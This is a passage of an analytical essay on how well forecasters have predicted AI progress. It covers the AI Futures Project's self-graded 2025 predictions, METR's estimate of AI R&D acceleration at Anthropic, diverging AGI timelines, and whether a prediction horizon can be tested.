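The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that the errors were mainly overestimates of the pace of progress. It estimated that progress on numerical measures was roughly 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

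The figure of 65% depends on how one combines the results. Seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, so the project averaged over categories to stop that subject dominating. A simple average of the predictions gives 75%. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete was at 104% of the predicted pace when compared with a typical run of the authors' model, and at 66% when compared with the graph they had first published, which contained an error.

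By August 2026 the project estimated that progress was running at 70–90% of the predicted pace, with about 75% as a working figure. Progress may have caught up somewhat with the predictions, but the project had also dropped some old ones from the calculation, including the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025. The project disclosed these choices, but they matter because it was grading its own forecasts.

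In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was now speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level reached five months earlier than in AI 2027. Less than three months before this update, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

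The estimate may be wrong. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The low end would be close to what some well-informed people expected. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* noted that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

### How far apart the dates are

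The expert panel's best-known date, 2050, assumes that artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100. The institute asked when most panelists would agree that it exists. It defined this as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the median date was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and another quarter after 2065. Counting the 20% chance that it doesn't, the experts' chance of it happening by 2050 is closer to 40% than 50%.

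The AI Futures Project's dates are much earlier and have moved in both directions. Its forecasters moved their dates later during 2025. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November all the authors predicted that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would exist before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

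Other forecasts fall between these groups. In February 2026, the public forecasting site Metaculus gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to a scorecard of Leopold Aschenbrenner's predictions, *Situational Awareness* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, even after METR's report. The International AI Safety Report 2026, the work of more than a hundred experts, gave no single date. It described progress up to 2030 as plausibly slowing or stopping, continuing at its recent rate, or accelerating dramatically.

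Some of this disagreement is about definitions. In July 2026, Metaculus forecast a "weakly general" AI for August 2028 and a stronger version for October 2032. But definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. AI that can do all white-collar work is fairly close to what the expert panel had in mind, and the panel's answers imply only about a 20% chance of that by 2039. The institute surveyed its panel before METR's November report, so a new survey might narrow the gap.

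### What would count as a prediction horizon

Weather forecasters know they can predict about ten days ahead because they make the same kind of forecast every day and compare it with a simple guess based on the local climate. People who forecast AI progress could run a similar test by answering the same questions about the year ahead every year and comparing their answers with a simple extrapolation of recent trends. If their errors grew each year and they gradually lost their advantage over extrapolation, prediction would be getting harder in the way Vinge's claim suggests.

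No one yet seems to have asked the same forecasters the same questions over several years. The 2022 tournament, the 2024 survey and the 2026 panel had different participants and different questions. Forecasting errors do look larger for 2026 than for 2025. One forecaster published his predictions in mid-January and wrote in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that by early March his figure for the length of software tasks already seemed clearly too low. But people are more likely to write about forecasts that fail in interesting ways, so such cases may not be typical.

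Faster progress can also make forecasts look worse even when foresight hasn't declined. Suppose a forecaster always expects each advance two months later than it happens. If the quantity she is forecasting doubles every seven months, the true value will be 22% above her forecast. If it doubles every four months, the true value will be 41% above. Her dates are off by two months either way, so a fair test should measure errors in time as well as in scores.

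If forecasts of AI are always too late, forecasters can correct for that by choosing earlier dates. The scorecard estimates that expert medians for AGI moved from about 2060 to about 2033 in six years. Those figures come from different surveys, but such a consistent drift suggests a bias that forecasters could reduce. Errors would be better evidence of a horizon if they remained large after forecasters had made every correction they knew how to make.

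Growing disagreement between experts would be another sign, since evidence should normally bring their forecasts closer together as an event approaches. The AI Futures Project told a reader that another year of data should, on average, reduce the uncertainty about automated coding, "or else we're messing something up". But they said uncertainty could easily rise if the event began to look further away, because the possible dates would then spread over more years. A temporary increase in disagreement is therefore weak evidence. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, so a test for a horizon would ideally track both over time.

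In November 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasters all expected automated research in 2027, after earlier medians of around 2028 to 2030. Because they use the same model and METR's report was the largest single influence on all of them, their agreement doesn't show that they can see further ahead.

### Hidden models and bad tests

Secrecy explains some of the recent surprises better than a horizon does. The acceleration that METR reported is hard to see in Anthropic's public models and becomes clear only when one includes its unreleased models. Insiders already partly knew about this acceleration before it surprised outsiders. In the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, published six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

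Even inside Anthropic, METR wrote, much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Anthropic cut from the published version most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so other forecasters can't check the reasoning. Access also doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at about 6%.

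Bad tests can make forecasters look either worse or better than they are. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites a review that found invalid questions in widely used tests, from 2% of the questions in one mathematics test to 42% in another. A forecaster may predict AI's ability correctly and still get the score wrong because of such errors. But once the best systems score 98%, almost anyone can predict next year's score to within two points.

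### Forecasts of the world afterwards

A few researchers have asked forecasters directly about AI's consequences. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey in which eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how society would change if AI sharply accelerated AI research. The institute has also asked its larger panel how important AI will be by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans, the comparison Vinge made in 1993. In spring 2026 the panel's experts gave level 8 a 35% chance, level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance.

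Nobody can score these answers yet, and they concern only the size of the change. An expert could be right that AI will matter as much as the rise of humans and still have no idea what that world will be like.

The nearest thing to evidence for Vinge's claim is that the forecasters of 2025 predicted AI's test scores better than its effects on revenue and public opinion. Epoch suggested that this was because they had less good data on those effects. Forecasters have no data on a world with superhuman minds, so their forecasts of it will probably be worse. But a lack of data is an ordinary reason for poor forecasts, and it would apply even if such minds were easy to understand.
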